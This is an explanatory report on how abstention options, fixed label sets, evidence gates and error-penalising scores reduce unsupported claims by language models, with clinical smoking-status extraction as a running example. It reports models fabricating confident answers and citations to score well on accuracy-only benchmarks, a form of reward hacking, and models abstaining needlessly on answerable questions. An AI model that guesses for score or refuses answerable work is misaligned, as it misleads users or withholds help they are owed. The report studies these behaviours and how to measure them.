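# Abstention options, fixed label sets and supplied evidence as ways to reduce unsupported assertions by language models

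## Unsupported assertions and three ways to limit them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. After developers train it on very large collections of writing, it can answer questions, summarise documents and fill in forms. It also produces unsupported assertions, which are definite claims that the evidence available to the model does not justify, whether or not they happen to be true. For example, it can state a diagnosis that appears nowhere in a patient's file.

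Some remedies require no retraining. One lets the model answer that it does not know. Another restricts the answer to a predefined list of labels. A third supplies documents or statistical results and requires the model to base its answer on them. Much of the research comes from medicine, where hospitals store much of their patient information as free text and want to extract reliable facts from it.

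### How a model produces an answer

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y1, y2, …, yn, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

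P(answer | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × … × P(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treat a model after its first stage of training as a probability distribution over plausible texts. "I don't know" is one of those texts, with its own probability, and the model outputs it only if it is selected over the definite answers.

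Suppose a prompt contains a medical note and asks whether the patient smokes. The first token of the answer is "No" with probability 0.6, "Yes" with probability 0.1, and something else, such as the start of a longer sentence, with probability 0.3. The 0.6 reflects how well "No" continues the text, which depends on the note but also on how such questions were usually answered in the training data and whether the prompt seems to call for a short reply. The reader sees only "No", and would see the same answer if the note had recorded that the patient never smoked.

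Researchers can measure a model's confidence more directly from its token scores. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, in which researchers show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the scores of the tokens "True" and "False". If the scores are a and b, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), so equal scores give one half. Researchers still need to check the result against the share of answers that turn out to be right, because a confident answer can be wrong.

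### A discharge note with nothing about smoking

A man leaves hospital after treatment for pneumonia. His discharge note lists the diagnosis, the antibiotics and a follow-up appointment, but does not mention smoking. Someone compiling a register of smokers gives the note to a language model and asks whether the patient smokes.

This case is common. In 2006 a US research programme called Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside (i2b2) released 502 clinical notes for a contest in extracting smoking status. *Building a tobacco user registry by extracting multiple smoking behaviors* (Palmer, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2019) lists 315 of these notes, or 63%, as "unknown", meaning that the note contains no information on smoking status.

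If the model answers "No", it will probably be right, but nothing in the note supports the answer. Fortune (2026) reported survey figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showing that 9% of American adults smoked cigarettes in 2025, so a "no" about a randomly chosen adult is true about nine times in ten. (Hospital patients are not a random sample, and their smoking rate may differ.) A register filled in this way would be correct for most people but would miss every smoker whose note doesn't mention smoking, even though the register is meant to find smokers. The note can also support a false "No", if the patient lied when he told his doctor that he had never smoked.

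Overconfidence is a separate problem, in which a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy. Suppose the notes for 1,000 patients don't mention smoking, and 910 of those patients don't smoke. A model that answers "No" for every patient with 99% confidence is overconfident. At 91% confidence it would be well calibrated, but each "No" in the register would still have no basis in the patient's note.

Authors use the word "hallucination" in different ways, which blurs these distinctions. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods, which excludes unsupported guesses that happen to be true. Terven and colleagues use an older division between factuality errors, which conflict with what is known about the world, and faithfulness errors, which concern the supplied text or the instructions. If a model is asked whether a man smokes and answers "No" without evidence, and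 he in fact does not smoke, the answer is a faithfulness error but not a factuality error. The broadest usage covers any output that is false or has no basis in the source.

Support also has to be judged claim by claim. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a student who asks an admissions assistant three things when its reference material covers only two. The worst reply for the reader gets the covered parts right and adds something the material does not contain, without flagging it. A summary of the discharge note has the same defect if it reports the pneumonia and the antibiotics correctly and then adds "he does not smoke". The accurate sentences make the invented one more believable.

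The rules of a task determine how much evidence a claim needs. For a 2008 contest on obesity and related diseases, i2b2 had doctors judge each record twice. Their "textual" judgments followed the text strictly and could be yes, no, questionable or unmentioned. Their "intuitive" judgments drew on implicit information, and the organisers dropped "unmentioned" from these as irrelevant. If the same rules were applied to smoking, a note that records emphysema but no tobacco would be "unmentioned" in a textual judgment and quite possibly "yes" in an intuitive one. Missing information would not count as a "no" under either rule. For *Using Implicit Information to Identify Smoking Status in Smoke-blind Medical Discharge Summaries*, Wicentowski and Sydes (2008) deleted all direct references to smoking from a set of notes and asked medical experts to guess the patients' smoking status. Their guidelines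 warned that missing information did not indicate a non-smoker.

### What each measure changes

The simplest change to the prompt is to add an abstention option: "Answer yes, no or I don't know." *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. Abstention can also be partial, as when a model declines to answer but then offers a guess. The survey includes refusals of harmful requests, which are a different subject. The option lets the model respond without claiming anything about the patient, but the prompt doesn't specify when to use it. The model may still answer "No" for a note that doesn't mention smoking. It may also answer "I don't know" for a note that records ten cigarettes a day, withholding an answer it could have given correctly.

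A fixed label set restricts the form of the answer. The 2006 contest used five labels: never, past, current, smoker at an unspecified time, and unknown. *Keyword-optimized template insertion for clinical note classification via prompt-based learning* uses only the model's scores for a few words, such as "yes", "no", "past" and "unknown", and rescales them into probabilities. Constrained decoding enforces a list during generation by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the rule, which shifts the blocked tokens' probability to the remaining ones. Both methods prevent the model from adding an unsupported quitting date or number of cigarettes. When a note doesn't mention smoking, the model can fill in the field without making a claim if the list includes a value such as "not stated". If the only options are "yes" and "no", every permitted answer is an unsupported assertion.

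In closed-book answering, the model is asked about the patient without being given the note, so it can draw only on its training, which presumably contained nothing about this man. Grounding means putting the note in the prompt and requiring the answer to rest on it, for instance by quoting the relevant sentence. The note in this example has no relevant sentence, and a model that follows the instruction will report that. Because a model may not follow the instruction, some systems add an evidence gate, a rule that permits a definite answer only when the evidence meets a stated condition. Palmer and colleagues built on a method with a simple gate, in which software searches each note for word stems such as "smok", "cig" and "tobac" and labels the note "unknown" if it finds none. The note in the running example would be labelled "unknown" without any judgement by a model. However, the gate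 checks only for words, so a note about smoke inhalation in a house fire would pass even if it didn't show whether the patient smokes.

Statistics can also serve as evidence for claims of the right scope. The survey figure of 9% justifies a statement about American adults, but not the assertion that a particular patient does not smoke.

The three measures overlap. A label list that includes "not stated" is also an abstention option, and an evidence gate needs a non-answer to return when its condition fails.

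### Three different non-answers

"I don't know", "the source does not say" and "none of the above" are different claims, and each can be true while another is false.

| Reply | What it is about | Silent note, options "yes" and "no" | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | The model's knowledge or ability | True, unless the model has other information | A search tool or a stronger model |
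| "The source does not say" | The document | True | Another document, or asking the patient |
| "None of the above" | The listed answers | False, since he either smokes or does not | A corrected list |

If an earlier clinic letter in the prompt describes the man as a smoker, "I don't know" is no longer justified, even though the discharge note still does not mention smoking. If the note does record his smoking status, but in an abbreviation the model cannot interpret, "I don't know" is accurate and "the source does not say" is wrong. If the note records that he quit ten years ago, but the form offers only "current smoker" and "never smoked", "none of the above" is correct, and the model needs to know his smoking history to give that answer.

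The main practical reason to keep the replies apart is that they call for different next steps. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that work on abstention typically encourages one generic refusal. They distinguish data uncertainty, where the question is ambiguous or lacks necessary information, from model uncertainty, where a unique answer exists but is beyond the model. Data uncertainty calls for clarification from the user, while model uncertainty calls for outside tools. Clinical coders have long made a related distinction. For example, the labels in *Extracting patient lifestyle characteristics from Dutch clinical text with BERT models* separate "Non-users", who explicitly do not use a substance, from "No information given".

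Many studies of language models do not distinguish "I don't know" from "none of these answers is correct". Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, give every question an option that reads "I Don't Know/None of the above", and make questions unanswerable by replacing the correct option with a wrong one. A model that picks the combined option gets the same score whether it noticed that every listed answer is wrong or had no idea. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) treat "ABSTAIN" as the right output when no listed choice is correct, so a word that suggests holding back is used to report that every choice is wrong. The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025) count "I don't know", "I can't say" and pointing out a fault in the question all as abstention.

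The same word can mean different things in different tasks. The prompts in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) include "Unknown" as an unexplained fifth option in ordinary multiple-choice questions. They also include it in logic problems, where it means that the given facts don't determine whether the hypothesis is true, so it can be the correct answer. An abstention rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact wording of the option and how the researchers built the questions.

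### Counting answers, errors and abstentions

A single accuracy figure is not enough to describe a system that may decline to answer. Suppose two systems face the same 100 questions. Seventy can be answered from the available material. The other 30 are like the smoking question, and any definite answer to them counts as an error, even if it happens to be true.

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
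| Answerable, answered correctly | 63 | 56 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | 7 | 4 |
| Answerable, abstained | 0 | 10 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 30 | 5 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 0 | 25 |

Accuracy over all questions is 63% for A and 56% for B. A does better on this measure because an abstention scores zero, the same as an error, which rewards guessing.

Two other measures come from the older study of classifiers with a "reject option", which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Selective risk is the share of answered questions that it answers wrongly. With C correct answers and E errors among N questions:

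coverage = (C + E) / N

selective risk = E / (C + E)

System A has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 37%. System B answers 65 questions and makes 9 errors, which gives a coverage of 65% and a selective risk of 9/65, or 13.8%. The two measures should be reported together, since a system can lower its risk by answering only the easiest questions. A system that always abstains has zero coverage and an undefined selective risk, because the formula divides by zero.

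B also abstained on 10 of the 70 answerable questions (14.3%), which neither figure shows directly. This rate is the usual measure of over-abstention, and Wen and colleagues list it among the standard metrics. Strictly, however, over-abstention means abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly, and an answerable question may still be too hard for the model. If B is simply A with a filter that withholds some answers, the filter withheld 7 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, because the table shows correct answers falling from 63 to 56 and errors on answerable questions falling from 7 to 4. Only the 7 withheld correct answers would then count as over-abstention in the strict sense.

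Usually no such twin system exists, so researchers have to estimate what a model could have done. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) does this by asking each question five times with different worked examples in the prompt and checking the replies. The paper acknowledges that "not generated" and "not known" are distinct, but for training it treats a failure to produce the answer as ignorance.

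Ranking A and B by one number requires putting a value on abstention, which is neither correct nor incorrect, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out. Accuracy on the answered questions alone avoids this choice, but only by ignoring lost coverage. Effective reliability, another of the metrics in the survey by Wen and colleagues, adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an error and gives nothing for an abstention. By this metric, B leads A by 47 points to 26. A user who needs some answer to every question, and can check each one easily, might still prefer A.

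B's lower risk could mean that it recognises its errors better or only that it answers fewer questions. To distinguish the two, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares methods at matched coverage. Doing the same here means ranking A's answers by confidence, keeping the top 65 and recomputing the risk. If 10 of those 65 were wrong, A's selective risk would be 15.4%, and most of B's apparent advantage would come from answering fewer questions.

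## Why models guess, and when abstaining scores better

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech attribute language models' guessing partly to tests that count only accuracy and partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token.

### Errors that arise in next-word training

A model can produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. To show this, Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with sorting true statements from false ones. In the sorting test, half of the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random picks from a set of plausible errors. A language model can take this test as it is. It accepts a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. For any model,

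error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is often tiny compared with |E|. The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their share of the training distribution. Next-word training tends to bring δ close to zero.

The factor of two comes from the two ways to fail the sorting test. One is to accept a false statement. Each false statement has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model accepts it only if its probability is above 1/|E|, so the model generates it with at least twice the probability it has in the test. The other is to reject a true statement. If δ is near zero, the rejected statements together receive about the right total probability, but each true one receives very little, so most of that total goes to false statements.

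Sorting correct from incorrect output is easy where there is a pattern to learn, which is why models rarely misspell words. No pattern links a person's name to a birthday, so the model must have seen the date. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, since these appear many times. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen.

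Errors are still avoidable in a finished product. The bound is informative only for models that match the statistics of their training text, and a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. The birthday argument also doesn't explain well why models often invent references to books and articles, since most real references appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

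### Tests that reward guessing

Later stages of training reduce these errors, but developers choose between models and methods partly by their scores on standard tests. Most tests give zero for both an abstention and an error, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Its ten-point scale gives unhelpful replies 3 or 4 and fair replies with factual errors 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a fabricated answer.

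Accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Although o4-mini was more accurate, it made almost four times as many errors. Much of its lead in accuracy came from being more willing to guess. When the researchers told both models to give their best guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

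Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, found a similar contrast between two small older models. In their benchmark, models are given randomly chosen people, works and organisations from the Wikidata database and must write a short overview of each with three specific facts. Software first checks whether the reply broadly matches the subject's description. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each passed this check on 38.8% of questions, which Robertson and colleagues interpret as equal breadth of knowledge.

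| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the description | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Hallucinated | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Abstained | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of replies that were not abstentions | 43.6% | 60.2% |

A "hallucination" in this table is a reply that does not match the description closely enough. The check agreed with human judges in only 79% of cases, so the figures are approximate. The two models would tie if only matching replies were counted, but Gemma gave nearly twice as many hallucinated replies. Models can also abstain too often. On the same benchmark, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

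Judging models by accuracy alone can also lead developers to reject a change that reduces wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of questions, but it also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. The other three models showed the same pattern.

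### The confidence threshold

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1−t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. Answering therefore pays when confidence exceeds t, and abstaining pays when it falls short. For a confidence of 0.6:

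| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by awarding t for an abstention and 0 for an error. *KGHaluBench* does something similar, awarding one point out of a possible three for an abstention.

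The rule goes back to Chow's work on the reject option, which lets a machine refuse to classify an input if its most probable class is not probable enough. Kalai and colleagues add an "open rubric", which puts the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself so that the model can adjust to it. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong figure for a lift's maximum load could kill someone, while a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm.

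The rule works only if the confidence figure is accurate. If a model reports 0.8 confidence for a group of answers but only 60% are correct, then at t = 0.75 it loses an average of 0.6 points per answer, whereas the reported confidence implies a gain of 0.2. Confidence must also vary with difficulty. A model that reports 0.6 for every question and is right 60% of the time is well calibrated, but under the rule it would either answer every question or abstain on all of them.

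The threshold also doesn't separate supported answers from lucky ones. In the earlier example of a discharge note that doesn't mention smoking, "No" has a 91% chance of being true if the patient resembles the average adult. At t = 0.9 the rule favours answering, with an expected score of +0.1. To discourage that answer, the grader has to judge answers against the note and count any definite answer as wrong because the note doesn't mention smoking.

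### Stating the penalty and training on it

Kalai and colleagues tested whether models respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers by adding one to each SimpleQA question. All four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) abstained more as the penalty rose. Stating a penalty of 1 raised average scores by 0.03 (Gemini 3 Pro) to 0.20 (Grok 4). But the models were still far too confident at penalties of 3 and 9, where every model scored below zero without the two-answer check and would have done better to decline every question.

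A stated penalty gives the model more information than just an "I don't know" option, which some medical tests add. However, a prompt's wording can also make the model abstain for reasons unrelated to its confidence.

Terven and colleagues compared prompting with two forms of training, using an open model, Qwen3-14B, with no access to documents. The first form, reinforcement learning, samples several responses to a question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The second leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a separate selector to predict whether that model's answer is correct. The system shows the answer only if the predicted probability exceeds t. They also tested a filter that needs less compute, based on the original model's "True" and "False" scores.

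They trained the reinforcement-learning versions at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested everything at 0.65 and 0.85. Utility in the table is the average score when a correct answer gets 1 − t, an error gets −t and an abstention gets 0. This rule leads to the same decisions as the scoring above. TriviaQA and NQ-Open are sets of factual questions, and all calibration used TriviaQA.

| Method | Utility, TriviaQA | Coverage, TriviaQA | Selective risk, TriviaQA | Utility, NQ-Open |
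|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, four versions | −0.027 to +0.009 | 27.5% to 46.3% | 22.1% to 31.0% | −0.077 to −0.023 |
| Filter on the model's raw confidence | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 |
| Same filter, calibrated | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector, calibrated | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
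| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |

Even when told the threshold, the untrained model answered most questions and lost points overall. Calibrating the filter, by fitting two numbers on 500 held-out questions to convert raw confidence into realistic probabilities, turned its loss into a small gain. On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and made fewer errors. This advantage held in all three training runs and after a partial human check of the automatic grading.

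The reinforcement-learning results are harder to interpret. All four versions answered far fewer questions than the prompted original and came close to zero utility. However, the planned comparisons were between versions, and none showed a consistent benefit from a particular recipe. One version received a penalty that varied with the stated threshold, and another received a fixed penalty. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about two percentage points in each, so neither adjusted much to the stakes. Terven and colleagues identify one difficulty in the method itself. If every sampled response to a question is an answer, a higher t lowers all their scores equally, so their scores relative to each other stay the same. The model gets a direct signal about the penalty for answering only when some of the samples abstain.

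On NQ-Open, every method did worse than always abstaining. The selector still ranked answers better than the original confidence score did, but probabilities calibrated on one set of questions did not carry over well enough to the other. A hospital that calibrates a system on one department's notes should therefore test it again before using it in another.

### Do incentives cause the guessing?

Kalai and colleagues prove that accuracy scoring favours guessing, and their experiments show that such scoring can make a useful remedy look harmful. They do not show that it caused existing models to guess. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but do not separate the two by experiment.

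Naboulsi tried to separate them by giving open models at different stages of training 900 requests for legal, scientific and medical references. Some requests had well-known references as answers, some had real but obscure ones, and some had none. A model is unlikely to produce the right reference in the last two cases, but an honest reply would be different in each. Training after the next-word stage raised the rate of fabricated references from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking explicitly for citations raised fabrication sharply in these later models but not in most of the base models. Before collecting the data, Naboulsi had predicted that this increase would be concentrated where fabrication should have been most tempting, but it was not. Models that have only learned to follow instructions might produce the same results, because a request for sources is an instruction to supply them.

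Naboulsi concludes that proof would require changing the reward during training. Terven and colleagues had done this in an earlier phase of their project, for factual questions instead of citations. They trained one version of each of three models with a reward that treats errors and abstentions alike, and another with a reward that penalises errors. When they scored both versions with penalties for errors, the penalty-trained version scored higher for all three models on both question sets, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. This is direct evidence that an accuracy-only reward produces guessing that loses more points when errors are penalised. However, the models were fairly small, and only one of the penalty-trained models scored above zero on either set.

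A more radical objection is that incentives are irrelevant. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, a response to the preprint of the incentives argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that a transformer, the standard design for language models, only extends patterns in text. It has to output something, and its token probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not whether a claim is true. On this view, rewarding abstention cannot help much because the model has no internal basis for deciding when to abstain. Their remedy, the Licensing Oracle, sits outside the model, checks each claim against a structured store of facts, and forces an abstention if the claim fails. They report that it blocked every false answer in their tests.

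The argument about output proves little, because "I don't know" is also output. The external gate's success shows that gates can work where someone has built a suitable store of facts, but not that training cannot reduce guessing. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that incentives may make guessing less frequent. Their claim that models have no internal basis for abstaining is more important, and researchers can test it by looking inside the models.

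### Signals inside the model

*AbstentionBench* (2025) showed that the problem extends beyond gaps in factual knowledge. It tested questions that nobody could answer as asked, such as those that lacked necessary information or rested on a false premise. Models trained to reason at length before answering also failed on these questions. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites *AbstentionBench* among the evidence that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solves the problem. One possible reason is that developers often train reasoning on problems that all have answers and reward only correct results.

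Nguyen and colleagues looked for where in a model the decision to answer forms. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the first token of each reply, they took the highest score of any token that could begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

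A randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the margin were unrelated to answerability. This suggests that models have some internal basis for abstaining. However, the margin still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

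Nguyen and colleagues next looked for the parts of the model responsible. A transformer consists of layers, and each layer contains components that add their outputs to a running total. The researchers attached an adjustable valve to every component and tuned the valves to widen the difference in margin between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the valves toward open and, separately, toward closed. Components whose valves stayed open despite the push to close them promote answering, while those whose valves stayed closed despite the push to open them promote abstention. Together, these made up a median of 5.2% of all components, and the researchers call them the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

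Components that promote answering tend to sit in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the lean towards an answer. Moderately amplifying the abstention components cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. However, removing the components that promote answering also made models answer more often, apparently because those components help to distinguish the two kinds of question.

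A small classifier trained on the circuit's activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 points better than the model's own margin. It also cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar classifier trained on randomly chosen components barely beat the margin, so the gain depended on the circuit. The models evidently contain usable information that they don't use. However, the study covers only questions without an answer, so it doesn't show that a model can detect when it gives the wrong birthday for a real person.

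### How current models trade errors against abstentions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a factual test for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that penalises errors. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5. At launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

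The models rank differently by accuracy, with Claude Fable 5.1 first at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, meaning that the model gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right. If c is the share it got right, its net score of 54 means that c − 0.11(1 − c) = 0.54, so c is about 59%.

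| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Partial or no answer | about 37% | about 10% |
| Selective risk | about 7% | about 24% |
| Net score (t = 0.5) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | about 45 | about 2 |

With these answers, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point (a threshold of roughly 0.35). Above that, Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher, and its lead grows quickly as the penalty increases. Either model might answer differently if the prompt stated the penalty. Part of Carbon's lower selective risk may come from skipping harder questions.

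A newer model can answer more questions correctly and still be no more reliable by this measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, on the earlier question set. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. This matched the increase in correct answers, so the net score stayed level.

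The hallucination rate is no better than accuracy as a single measure, because a model can lower it by declining to answer nearly every question. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%, but is not among the top three on net score. On the earlier question set, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters.

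## What happens when abstention is offered as an answer

A multiple-choice question can include abstention as an option without stating a penalty for wrong answers. A model that is unsure can then abstain simply by choosing that option. Accuracy scoring does not reward abstaining, but several research groups have used medical exam questions to test whether models do it anyway.

### Four versions of each question

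In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MedAbstain from 1,007 MedQA questions and 1,000 AMBOSS questions. MedQA draws on the US medical licensing exam, and AMBOSS is a private collection with five levels of difficulty. Each question in the benchmark comes in four versions.

| Version | Abstention option | Key fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Present |
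| Option added | Yes | Present |
| Fact removed | No | Missing |
| Both changes | Yes | Missing |

The researchers removed a fact by having GPT-4.1-mini list the key facts in the question, choose the one whose absence would make the correct answer hardest to reach, and rewrite the question without it. A question about a rash, for example, might lose the sentence that mentions a recent tick bite. They inserted the abstention option at a random position among the answer choices. The original correct answer stays among the choices in every version and is the only one counted as correct.

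Annotators checked 49 of the shortened questions and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 (78%). Even without the missing facts, GPT-4.1 still chose the correct answer for 69% of the shortened MedQA questions, compared with 82% of the originals. An ideal model would therefore abstain on many of the shortened questions, but not all.

The researchers tested open models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and four OpenAI models. In the prompt, they told each model that only one option was correct and asked it to "make your best effort and select the correct answer". They did not explain the abstention option or when to use it.

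### Prediction sets as a measure of uncertainty

Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, a statistical method that converts a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. A model that has narrowed a question down to one answer gets a set of one, and a model that can rule nothing out gets the whole list. The method has four steps:

1. Set aside some questions with known answers for calibration. MedAbstain uses 30% of its questions for this and tests on the other 70%.
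2. For each calibration question, compute a score of 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct answer. A high score means that the model gave the correct answer little chance.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, here 10%, and find the value q that 90% of the calibration scores do not exceed.
4. For each new question, put every answer into the set whose own value of 1 − p is at most q.

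Suppose q is 0.92. The set then contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.08. If a model gives five answers the probabilities 0.70, 0.15, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02, the set has three members. If it gives one answer a probability of 0.95, the set has only one member.

Averaged over many questions, the sets contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, though this is not guaranteed for each question. The guarantee requires the new questions to resemble the calibration questions, but it does not require accurate probabilities. A model with poor probabilities gets a looser threshold and larger sets, so set size can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

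MedAbstain also uses a second score, which adds the probabilities of all answers at least as probable as the one being scored. In the example, the third answer would score 0.70 + 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.94. The set sizes below use the simpler score.

### How often the models abstained

The table shows results for six of the 21 models that answered the MedQA questions directly, without worked examples or written reasoning.

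| Model | Set size, original | Option added | Fact removed | Both changes | Abstained, option added | Abstained, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 | 2.87 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 3.48 | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Phi-4 | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.48 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.54 | 2.95 | 3.08 | 3.72 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.26 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 4.68 | 38.2% | 48.9% |
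| Qwen3-14B | 2.93 | 4.44 | 3.42 | 4.76 | 22.2% | 27.9% |

Adding an abstention option enlarged the average set for all 21 models. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the option increases both uncertainty and safe abstention, and does so far more than removing information does. The increase in abstention is partly due to the setup, because a model cannot select an option that isn't there. Abstention rates were mostly low, with the median model abstaining on 2.7% of the intact questions and 3.5% of those missing a key fact.

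Qwen models produced most of the abstentions, and some of these were not due to missing information. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of its series, abstained on 41% of intact questions and 39% of shortened ones. Annotators judged that 38 of 49 cases called for abstention. Qwen models abstained in only 5 of those 38, and in 2 of the other 11.

According to the published tables, the four OpenAI models never abstained. These zeros may be wrong, because GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on MedQA fell from 54% to 41% when the researchers added the abstention option. Either the unused option led the model to choose more wrong answers, or the software failed to count some abstentions.

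Examples in the prompt also affected abstention rates. In one set of tests, the researchers put four solved questions before each new one. For intact questions, abstention was never the correct answer in the examples, and 13 of the 17 open models abstained less often than without examples. For shortened questions, abstention was correct in about a quarter of the example pool, and 11 of the 17 models abstained more often. Machcha and colleagues report a negligible average effect, but that average combines these opposite changes.

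### Does the extra option enlarge the set by itself?

Larger sets do not necessarily mean that a model has become less certain, because adding an option can itself make them larger. The clearest example is GPT-4.1-nano when it had to reason step by step on MedQA. Its average set grew from exactly 5 options to exactly 6 when abstention was added. MedQA questions have five answers, so the sets contained every available option both before and after.

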